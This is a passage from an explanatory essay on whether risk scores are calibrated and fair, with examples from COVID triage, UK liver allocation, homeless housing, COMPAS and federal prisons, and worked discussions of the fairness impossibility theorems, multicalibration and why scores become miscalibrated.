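| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
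| 8–11 | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Overall, a given score overstated Black patients' risk of death relative to white patients', though not in every band. Miller and colleagues estimated the effect on rationing by relaxing the cut-offs for Black patients until those who qualified had the same death rate as the white patients who qualified, after adjusting for differences between hospitals. This required a two-point change. Under a Pennsylvania plan, the change would have let in another 15.6% of Black patients in a severe shortage that left room only for scores below 6, and another 2.3% in a mild shortage.

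The 15.6% is probably too high, because matching the average death rates of two groups lets in people whose own risk is well above the average. The 15.6% are Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, whose death rate was 9.4%. That is slightly lower than the 11.1% for white patients with the same scores, so a hospital trying to save the most lives should put these Black patients ahead of those white patients. But it is much higher than the 3.8% for white patients with scores below 6, most of whom should still go first.

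In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of error among patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients, and in a simulation it wrongly kept 9.4% of Black patients out of the top priority group. Part of the error comes from creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure how well the kidneys work. Black patients tend to have more of it than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, and leaving it out of the score reduced the error.

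*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA and two similar scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group. The error was largest for African American and Hispanic patients, which would push them back in a queue that favours patients with better predicted survival. An equal error in every group would not change the order. The study shares a database with Miller's, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

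All this evidence comes from patients without COVID-19, and SOFA may work worse for those who have it. According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, many plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only 33% of COVID-19 patients with such scores died. Age was a better predictor. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients with COVID-19 had higher SOFA scores than other patients, but their rate of death in hospital was not significantly different. This is consistent with the score overstating their risk.

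In April and May 2020, six Boston-area hospitals gave intensive care patients a priority score that combined SOFA with long-term illness or life expectancy, but they found enough ventilators and never had to ration. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, analysed 498 of these patients. Of the Black patients, 15.2% were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients.

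Miscalibration may not explain that gap. The score showed no significant calibration error for Black or white patients, although 79 Black patients are too few to rule one out. Black patients were also more likely to have COVID-19 (72%, compared with 32% of white patients). Even a perfectly calibrated score would give a sicker group lower priority if the hospital favours patients who are likely to survive. Whether that is fair depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve with its beds.

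Riviello and colleagues also compared the score with a lottery among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone without one would die. With a shortage of 140 ventilators, the score led to 76 extra deaths and a lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. With a shortage of 30, the score led to 8 and a lottery to 23. In the larger shortage, the score's extra deaths included 44% of the Black patients and 29% of the others. A lottery was not consistently better for any racial group, so replacing the score with one would have led to more deaths without clearly helping the patients whom critics of the score were worried about.

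These deaths are all hypothetical. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in spring 2021 that no hospital had yet put its crisis plan into effect.

### The UK's liver score

In the UK, a faulty score has affected who gets donated livers. Until 2018, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a donated liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the country's organ donation service, then began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients nationwide, using the Transplant Benefit Score. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor to predict how long the patient would live with the liver and without it. The patient with the largest difference between the two predictions gets the first offer.

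Young patients can gain decades from a transplant, but the score counts only the next five years, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Almost everyone is likely to survive most of that period with a new liver, so the ranking depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without one.

Researchers measured the effect by modelling the scores of patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 25 to 49 and patients aged 60 or over had equally severe liver disease, and their median predicted survival with a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,573 and 1,599 days (five years is 1,826 days). Without a transplant, it was 861 days for the younger patients and 263 for the older ones, so their median scores were 706 and 1,317. Many younger patients had to become extremely ill before they were likely to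 get an offer, while some older patients could reach the necessary score before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant.

The developers chose a five-year limit because longer follow-up data were not readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate how much younger people would gain. As with the American cost software, a model could predict its chosen outcome perfectly and still put patients in the wrong order. The scheme's stated purpose was to give livers to those who would gain the most life, although giving them to those who would die soonest is also defensible.

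*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter in *The Lancet*, drew attention to a different error, which harmed patients with liver cancer. If two patients were otherwise identical, the score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, and so gave that patient lower priority. Narayanan and colleagues report that patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

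The likely cause is that the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups also differed in other ways. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the original reference patient had a bilirubin level of 22 in the cancer model and 62 in the other. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver is failing. Defenders of the score replied that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that the cancer can return after an early transplant. These reasons might justify giving them lower priority, but not predicting that cancer would lengthen a patient's life.

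NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). In 2025 it was still evaluating and changing the scheme after a formal review.

Despite these faults, the scheme may have saved lives overall. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Later results are less impressive. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Some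 of the early improvement may also have come from sharing livers nationally instead of locally. When the score wrongly passed over a cancer patient, someone else got that liver, so the overall death rate could fall even if the patients who missed out were seriously harmed.

### Housing for homeless people

Many American cities have ranked homeless people for subsidised housing using the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that gives a single adult up to 17 points for problems such as illness, drug use and a long time without a home. Brown, Cummings and colleagues found in *Reliability and validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool* (2018) that people often got different scores when they retook the questionnaire, and that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness services. The consultancy C4 Innovations found in *Coordinated Entry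 Systems* (2019) that white people scored higher on average than people of colour, which gave them higher priority for housing.

Average scores may differ because one group really is worse off, so a difference doesn't prove miscalibration. To prove it, researchers would have to compare what later happened to people of different races who had the same score. But the questionnaire asks people to tell a stranger about drug use, trauma and mental illness, and anyone reluctant to do so loses points. OrgCode, the company behind the tool, announced in 2020 that it would phase it out. The scores affected decisions about housing, but these studies don't establish how many people missed out on a home because of them.

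### Better scores or more places?

An agency with spare money can improve its score or pay for more places. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two mathematically and with German data on long-term unemployment. Better prediction helps the worst-off most when the existing score is almost useless or nearly perfect. Between those extremes, a small increase in places usually reaches more of them than a small improvement in prediction, although the choice also depends on what each costs.

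Correcting a group's miscalibrated scores can be more worthwhile than this suggests, because it may need no new information about any applicant. In the example with 200 places, correcting B's scores brings 20 more people in need into the programme. If the city left the scores alone, it would have to add about 33 places to reach as many, and A would still have most of the places. But 200 of the 400 applicants need the programme, and even with corrected scores it reaches only 120 of them. To help the other 80, the city would need more places or a score that better distinguishes applicants who need the programme from those who don't.

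## Can a score be right on average and wrong for a group or a person?

An overall calibration check can miss large errors in a score, because overestimates for one group can cancel underestimates for another. Suppose a court uses a score that puts each defendant's risk of a new arrest at 20%, 40% or 60%, and that 100 men and 100 women receive each prediction.

| Predicted risk | Men with a new arrest | Women with a new arrest | Rate for everyone |
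|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 20% |
| 40% | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 40% |
| 60% | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 60% |

The calibration curve for all 600 people lies exactly on the diagonal, but the score is wrong for everyone in the table. If the court detains people at a threshold of 50%, it will jail 100 women whose real risk is 48% and release 100 men whose real risk is 52%.

Errors in a small group are especially hard to see in an overall average. If one defendant in five is a woman, a 3-point underestimate for men cancels a 12-point overestimate for women. Correcting the overall curve may not remove these errors. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a study of hospital patients, a standard correction that adjusts everybody's predictions by the same formula improved overall calibration but widened the differences between groups.

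### COMPAS and women

Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. Among people with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale. A judge who assumes the same reoffending rate for everyone with a 7 will therefore be wrong about at least one sex.

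The obvious remedy is to use a separate scale for each sex, as PATTERN and Wisconsin do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that taking gender into account at sentencing violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because accounting for gender made the scores more accurate. It did not rule on whether the practice violates equal protection, the constitutional rule under which American courts closely scrutinize official decisions based on sex or race.

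Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that ignoring sex discriminates against women here, because the court then jails women who are less dangerous than men it releases. With accurate scores for both sexes, a court could detain fewer people without reducing public safety. This seems right, but the same argument would allow race as a predictor wherever it improved accuracy, and many people who accept separate scales for women would reject that.

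### The dispute over race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County. It counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk and compared the errors for each race. The table combines the error rates that Long reports with base rates from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The last row follows from the others.

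| Measure | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 39% | 51% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| Had a new arrest, among those flagged | 59% | 63% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which showed that a high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races. Others who defended COMPAS showed that this was also roughly true at each individual score.

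Both sides' numbers were correct. Some critics said that ProPublica's cutoff was too low and that 7 would have been fairer, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cutoff too. She then proved that some difference in error rates is unavoidable whenever a flag is equally reliable in two groups with different base rates.

### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova's proof uses four quantities, all measured within one group:

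- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the event whom the score does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the event whom the score flags.

In a group of N people, pN have the event, and the score flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These true positives are a fraction PPV of everyone flagged, so for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the event gives

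FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the flag is never wrong, in which case the FPR is zero in both groups.

The National Institute of Justice published all four quantities for PATTERN, so the formula can be checked against data on real prisoners. Here a flag means a medium or high rating on the general scale.

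| Men | p | PPV | FNR | FPR from the formula | FPR reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.432 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.76 × 0.39 × 0.63 = 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Black | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 1 × 0.515 × 0.77 = 0.40 | 0.41 |

The small discrepancy for Black men comes from rounding.

The formula also helps show how much of this gap is hard to avoid because of base rates. PATTERN's flag is less reliable for Black men: 66% of those flagged returned to custody or had a new arrest, compared with 72% of flagged white men. If the flag had been right 72% of the time for Black men too, while still missing 23% of those who reoffended, their FPR would have been 0.30, and about half the gap would have remained. To remove the rest with an equally reliable flag, PATTERN would have had to miss about half of the Black men who reoffended.

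### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a fraction v of the people with a score of v have the event.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the event have the same average score in both groups.
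- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do have the event have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

A few lines of algebra explain why. Call the average score x among people without the event and y among people with it. If the score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

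p = (1 − p)x + py, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, either the score is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results hold for any method of scoring, including a judge's unaided estimates of risk.

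Petersen and colleagues point out that scores can be calibrated within groups while the yes-or-no decisions have equal FPRs and equal FNRs, although people often take these theorems to rule this out. A court could do this by setting different thresholds for different groups, for example. The flag would then have a different PPV in each group, and a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same risk might get different decisions. The theorems also don't justify a gap of any particular size, as the PATTERN figures show.

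### Which standard matters?

The case for equal error rates rests on who is harmed by mistakes. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged a heavier penalty. If the flag added 30 days in jail, then on the Broward figures Black defendants with no new arrest would serve an average of 6.4 more days than white defendants with no new arrest. This gap would arise even though the flag was equally reliable for both races, and none of these defendants did anything to deserve the extra time.

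Long argues that this comparison doesn't measure fairness. He says miscalibration between groups is unfair because it has the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a court that detained everyone with an 8 would accept a 40% chance of needlessly jailing a Black defendant but a 20% chance for a white one.

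He says unequal false positive rates involve no such double standard. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a class by the same rubric. In each section, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve it, and the rest deserve an A. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while the second has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B.

| Section | Bs given | Bs that should have been As | Papers that deserve an A | FPR |
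|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Second | 20 | 4 | 10 | 40% |

A student in the second section who wrongly gets a B can complain about the mistake. But according to Long, he has no reason to wish he were in the first section, where the teacher would have graded his paper the same way, so he can't complain that the teacher was unfair to his section.

The example doesn't explain why good papers in the second section get Bs four times as often. If the teacher treats the sections alike, either its good papers look more like B papers or the section was unlucky. A defendant's record can look worse than his conduct for a bad reason, such as heavier policing where he lives. Long accepts this, and thinks COMPAS is probably miscalibrated as a measure of crime because it predicts arrests. But the remedy is a better measure of crime, and equalising the false positive rates would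 correct the miscalibration only by luck.

Long also argues that equal FPRs can require absurd policies. Suppose a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of arrest. Black residents who would not be arrested would get the money more often than white residents who would not be, so the city would have to make it harder for Black residents to qualify in order to equalise the FPRs. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that equalising error rates often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or some high-risk members of another as low-risk, which can leave both groups worse off.

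Long's argument is stronger for decisions made at a fixed threshold, because the threshold represents the same risk for everyone only if the score is calibrated within groups. But error rates still matter. Long himself notes that needless detention may do more damage in a community where it is already common, and if so, the threshold should be higher there. A large gap in FPRs is therefore a good reason to investigate a score, even if it doesn't prove that the score is unfair.

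### Calibrated within groups and still unfair

A score can also be calibrated within every named group while ignoring information that would help some of their members. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at addresses estimates a 20% risk for all of them. If it lends only to applicants with an estimated risk below 15%, it turns everyone away, including the half whose risk is 5%.

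The bank's score is calibrated within racial groups as long as Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at the same rate. A bank could choose such a score deliberately to avoid lending to minorities, or arrive at it carelessly by leaving out income and credit history. Long concludes that people can make two separate demands of a score. It shouldn't expose their group to more risk of error than other groups, and it shouldn't expose anyone to more risk of error than necessary. Calibration within groups meets only the first demand.

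### Multicalibration

One response is to check many more groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard called multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated, within a small error, in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, and they need not involve race or sex. The list might include every large enough group that can be defined by combining four facts in the data. In the redlining example, "applicants with a good credit history" would be on the list, so the bank could not give them all a 20% risk.

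The algorithm for achieving this starts with any existing score. It looks for a group on the list whose members with a given prediction have an event rate noticeably different from that prediction, and moves those members' predictions to match the rate. This may make the score miscalibrated for an overlapping group, so the algorithm searches again. The process must eventually stop, because each correction reduces the average squared difference between predictions and real risks by at least a minimum amount, and that average can't fall below zero.

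In an example with 400 people, 100 of each type, everyone starts with a prediction of 30%. The only groups on the list are men, women, younger people and older people.

| Type | Real risk | Initial prediction | After correcting men and women | After correcting younger and older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Older men | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Younger women | 30% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
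| Older women | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Men have an event rate of 40% and women 20%, so the algorithm changes their predictions to those rates. It then checks younger people with a prediction of 40%, who are all men, finds a rate of 50%, and raises their prediction to 50%. The other three corrections work the same way. All four types end up with the right prediction, although "younger men" was not on the list of groups to check.

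That result depends on the pattern of risks. If younger men and older women had a 50% risk and younger women and older men had 10%, each of the four listed groups would have a rate of 30%. Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list, so the algorithm would stop immediately, with every prediction wrong by 20 points.

### How much data it needs

Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, because the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But under the guarantee that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved, halving the permitted error requires about 45 times as many people. Later methods need a much smaller increase. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026), the best possible method needs roughly eight times as many people to halve the error, and standard methods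 need about 16 times as many.

In practice, correcting a score group by group tends to leave out small groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a hospital study whose main analysis excluded any group with less than 0.1% of the patients, to avoid fitting corrections to noise. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* reports that Barda and colleagues recalibrated the old American heart equations and a fracture score for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, social status and immigration history. They had more than a million patients for each score, far more than most courts or hospitals have records for, but still set a minimum group size of 5,000.

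### Does it help in practice?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They defined 10 to 20 groups in each dataset and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. Isotonic regression is an older correction that adjusts everyone's predictions with the same rising curve, regardless of group.

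| Data and model | Before correction | Best multicalibration result | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, neural network | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes (a crude model) | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Offensive online comments, language model | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Most medical and criminal justice scores use data in tables. On such data, multicalibration did little for models that were already well calibrated overall, and the improvement for the neural network in the first row was not statistically significant. Badly calibrated models improved a lot, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. Multicalibration was more useful for large image and language models. In one set of medical images, it cut the worst group's error from about 7 points to 2.

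Multicalibration also uses data that could have gone into building a better model. On mortgage data, getting the lowest group error reduced accuracy by about 2%. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite these results when they ask whether explicit multicalibration is worth doing.

Results from industry are more favourable. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. In live tests, the method did significantly better than a standard correction on 24 of 27 models. But Meta has far more data than a court does. Records of who reoffended or fell ill can also be unreliable. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) finds that correction is especially useful for models built on imperfect outcome data, because these models have larger errors to begin with.

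It would make sense for most institutions to check a few important groups before trying anything this elaborate. A simple table was enough to show the gap between men and women in Broward County, and scoring them on separate scales would fix it.

### Which group does a person belong to?

Calibrating a score for more groups, however many, cannot guarantee the right prediction for each person. Hansen and colleagues point out that any imperfect score is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it gets wrong. Nobody can identify that group in advance, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask for accuracy only in groups that someone could have picked out from the data beforehand. A group that does better than predicted may have been overlooked, or may just have been lucky.

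This leaves what philosophers call the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and each group has its own event rate. For example, a Black woman who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year belongs to four groups whose members returned to custody or were arrested again within three years at these rates, according to the National Institute of Justice's figures.

| Group | Rate |
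|---|---|
| Everyone released | 45% |
| Black people | 48% |
| Women | 31% |
| Black women | 27% |

Knowing only that she is Black would raise the estimate of her risk slightly, but knowing that she is also a woman lowers it to well below average. All four rates are correct, and none is uniquely her own risk. The reason to use the narrowest group is that it takes the most into account, but it still leaves out her age, her criminal record, her family and perhaps a job offer. Each of these facts defines a narrower group with a different rate.

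Narrowing the group eventually leaves too few people to measure a rate reliably. The 2019 data include 96 Asian women, one of whom had a new arrest for violence. That is a rate of 1%, and one more arrest would have doubled it. A group narrowed to a single woman has no rate to estimate, because she either reoffends or does not.

Even the "true risk" in the mathematics of fairness is a rate of this kind. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define it as the probability of the event given all the information available to the algorithm. Under this definition, if the prison starts recording job offers, everyone's true risk changes without anyone becoming more or less dangerous.

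### When equally good models disagree

For the same reason, two models can be equally accurate and still give the same person very different risk scores. In the multicalibration example with 400 people, one model uses only sex and predicts 40% for men and 20% for women. Another uses only age and predicts 40% for younger people and 20% for older people. Both are perfectly calibrated, with the same AUC and the same average error.

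| Type | Real risk | Model using sex | Model using age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Older men | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Younger women | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Older women | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The models' scores differ for half of the people. With a detention threshold of 35%, a court using the first model would detain the older men and release the younger women, and a court using the second would do the opposite. The courts could not determine which model to prefer by testing overall accuracy or calibration.

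A model that used both age and sex would be better than either model alone, so the disagreement here is a sign that each model leaves out something useful. That won't always be so easy to fix, because the missing fact may not be recorded anywhere. Long mentions a real case in which the choice of model could matter to individuals. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a model using only a defendant's age and number of past arrests predicted about as well as COMPAS. The simple model gives two defendants with the same age and number of past arrests the same risk, whereas COMPAS can give them different scores. A defendant detained because of such a difference could fairly ask why the court chose the model that rated him a higher risk.

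Calibration means only that a person's risk score matches how often the outcome occurs among people with the same score. If the score is also calibrated within groups, it doesn't systematically exaggerate the risk of people of that person's race or sex. Even then, a different and equally good model could give that person a different score.

### Can group statistics justify how someone is treated?

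Many people object to any decision made this way. A defendant may say that a court should judge him by what he has done, not by what other people with similar records went on to do.

One reply is that nobody can predict anything about a person without generalising from others. A doctor expects a drug to help a patient because it helped earlier patients. A judge who thinks a defendant is unreliable relies on memories of people who seemed similar, and those people are a reference class too.

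This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer the judge's hunch, but not to someone who thinks the court shouldn't detain people on predictions at all. Long says that abolishing most pretrial detention is plausibly the fairest option.

Another reply is that treating someone as an individual means using the relevant facts about them, which a good score does better than a crude one. The redlined customer has a strong complaint because the bank ignored her credit history, but someone whose score already reflects everything useful the institution could reasonably find out has a much weaker one. This reply seems convincing for loans and medicine but is harder to accept when the predicted event is a crime, because the defendant can still decide not to commit it.

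Philosophers of law test these intuitions with cases such as one in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one refused to join in. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think it wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone. Defenders of risk scores can answer that a conviction blames someone for a past act, while detention before trial only manages a future risk, as quarantine does. But quarantine usually lasts for a limited time and ends when tests show the person is not infectious. A defendant in jail has no comparable way to show that he would have come back to court.

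## Why do scores go wrong, and when can they be corrected?

Most risk scores fit the people whose records their developers used, but go wrong when an institution applies them to different people, or to similar people many years later. Other scores are wrong from the start, because the developers had too few records or because the records didn't contain the outcome that mattered. Depending on the cause, a small adjustment may be enough to correct a score, or no adjustment may work.

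### A different mix of people

A score built where an event is common tends to overestimate risk where the event is rarer. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of university hospitals, which may see more patients with a disease than regional hospitals do. A score can also underestimate risk where the event is more common. CHARGE-AF, which predicts atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and was built from community studies, underestimated risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects this and other cases in which researchers had looked for the cause of an error.

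Scores adjust automatically to some differences between groups of patients. If a hospital has older patients and age is one of the predictors, the predictions will be higher there. Whether this is enough to keep the score calibrated depends partly on what it predicts. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), calibration often holds when the mix of patients changes if the score predicts a future event, but not if it diagnoses a disease the patient already has.

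Suppose a blood test is positive in 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. If 20% of a group of patients have the disease, half of those who test positive have it. In a group where 50% have the disease, that figure rises to 80%. A score that gives everyone with a positive test a 50% risk is right in the first group and much too low in the second, although the test works equally well in both. High blood pressure, by contrast, helps to cause heart attacks, so a clinic with more patients with high blood pressure will have more heart attacks, but the risk at any given blood pressure may be the same as elsewhere.

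### Change over time

Scores can go wrong when medical practice and people's habits change after developers collect their data. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a score for heart disease and related conditions, built on data from 1989 to 2005, that overestimated risk in Australians studied between 2004 and 2012. By then more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs. Changes in how much salt and trans fat Americans eat may be one reason the old American heart equations came to overestimate risk. A prostate cancer score based on older biopsies underestimated risk because doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples instead of 6, and pathologists had begun to grade more cancers as serious.

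Koepke and Robinson apply this argument to bail in *Danger Ahead*. Within five years, legislators in all fifty American states had changed their pretrial systems. If a court starts reminding defendants of their hearings, more of them will attend. A score built on cases from before the reform still predicts the old rate of missed hearings, so it is too high, and the court may jail people who would have attended.

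A randomised trial in California gives some idea of the size of this error. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,709 clients of a public defender's office, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive text messages before each hearing. Judges issued warrants for 12.1% of the clients without reminders because they missed their first hearing, compared with 9.7% of those with reminders. The share jailed because of a missed hearing was 6.6% without reminders and 5.2% with them. A score calibrated to the clients without reminders would overestimate the risk for those who received them by about a quarter.

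If reminders reduced everyone's odds of missing court by the same proportion as in this trial, the 37% risk at a court score of 4 in New Mexico would fall to about 31%. But reminders may do little for someone who has no transport or can't get time off work, so the error is probably larger for some defendants than for others. The effect also varies from place to place. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier trials, of which two found clear reductions, of 26% and 39%, and three found no statistically significant effect. Koepke and Robinson are probably right about the direction of the error, but a court would need its own recent data to know how large it is.

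### Too few records, or different measurements

A model built with many predictors and few patients is likely to overfit, which makes its predictions for new patients too extreme. Developers can reduce overfitting by using a simpler model or a fitting method that shrinks the predictors' weights, but Van Calster and colleagues warn that neither reliably solves the problem in a small dataset. They think it is sometimes reasonable not to build a model.

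Sites can also measure the same predictor differently. Research studies of prostate cancer usually ask every man about his family history and count even a minor cancer in an elderly distant relative. Doctors in clinics tend to record a family history only if it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in clinic records than in research data, and a score built on research data will give it too little weight in the clinic.

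Calibration results don't always show which of these problems a score has. The heart model tested in Innsbruck predicts obstructive coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, in patients with stable chest pain. Its developers used data on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, and 31% of these patients had the disease. Among the 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% had it. A higher base rate would normally make a diagnostic model's predictions too low, but these were too high. The calibration intercept of −1.04 means the real odds of disease were, on average, about 35% of the predicted odds.

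The slope of 0.63 means that the predictions were also too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. But the developers had about 1,760 patients with the disease, which seems plenty for a standard regression model. Perhaps Innsbruck's doctors recorded symptoms differently, or sent different kinds of patients for testing. Van Calster and colleagues don't give a cause, but they report that re-estimating every predictor's weight on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

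### Outcomes missing from the records

Some scores accurately predict the wrong thing, like the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. Bail tools have a similar problem. Judges and lawyers often talk about "flight risk", but *Defining Flight Risk* points out that the tools use the much broader risk that a defendant will fail to appear for a court date. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain score miss a hearing, and 3 of those 30 have fled. A score of 30% is calibrated for missed hearings, but a judge who takes it as the risk of flight overestimates that risk tenfold.

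Other outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions. Only released defendants can miss court, so nobody knows whether the detained ones would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It causes miscalibration when judges decide whom to release using information that the score doesn't include.

For example, suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back, and their risk of missing court is 10%. The other fifty have a risk of 40%. The judge releases the first fifty and detains the rest, so 10% of those released miss court. A score built on these outcomes gives every defendant with this kind of record a 10% risk, but their average risk is 25%. If the court then relies on the score and releases everybody, two and a half times as many people as predicted will miss court. If the judge had mistakenly detained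 the safer fifty and released the others, the score would have been too high instead.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the same people are missing from them. Researchers can partly check such a score using cases from lenient judges, who detain fewer people and so leave fewer outcomes unknown. Outdated bail scores are also hard to detect, because a defendant who is in jail because an old score overstated his risk can't show that the score was wrong.

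### How using a score changes the outcomes

A score can also look wrong because doctors acted on it and the treatment worked. Suppose a score correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Their doctors prescribe a drug that halves the risk, and 20 of the patients have a heart attack. Anyone comparing predictions with outcomes would conclude that the score doubles the true risk. If the hospital then lowers these patients' scores to 20%, and its threshold for the drug is 30%, doctors will stop prescribing it and the risk will go back up to 40%. Software that updates a score automatically could make this mistake without anyone noticing.

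The reverse can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get it. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital is now treating the patients who benefit least.

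The invented figures below, for 100 patients of each kind, show what happens to tests of the model. The hospital treated everyone before it used the model.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before the model was used | Survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |

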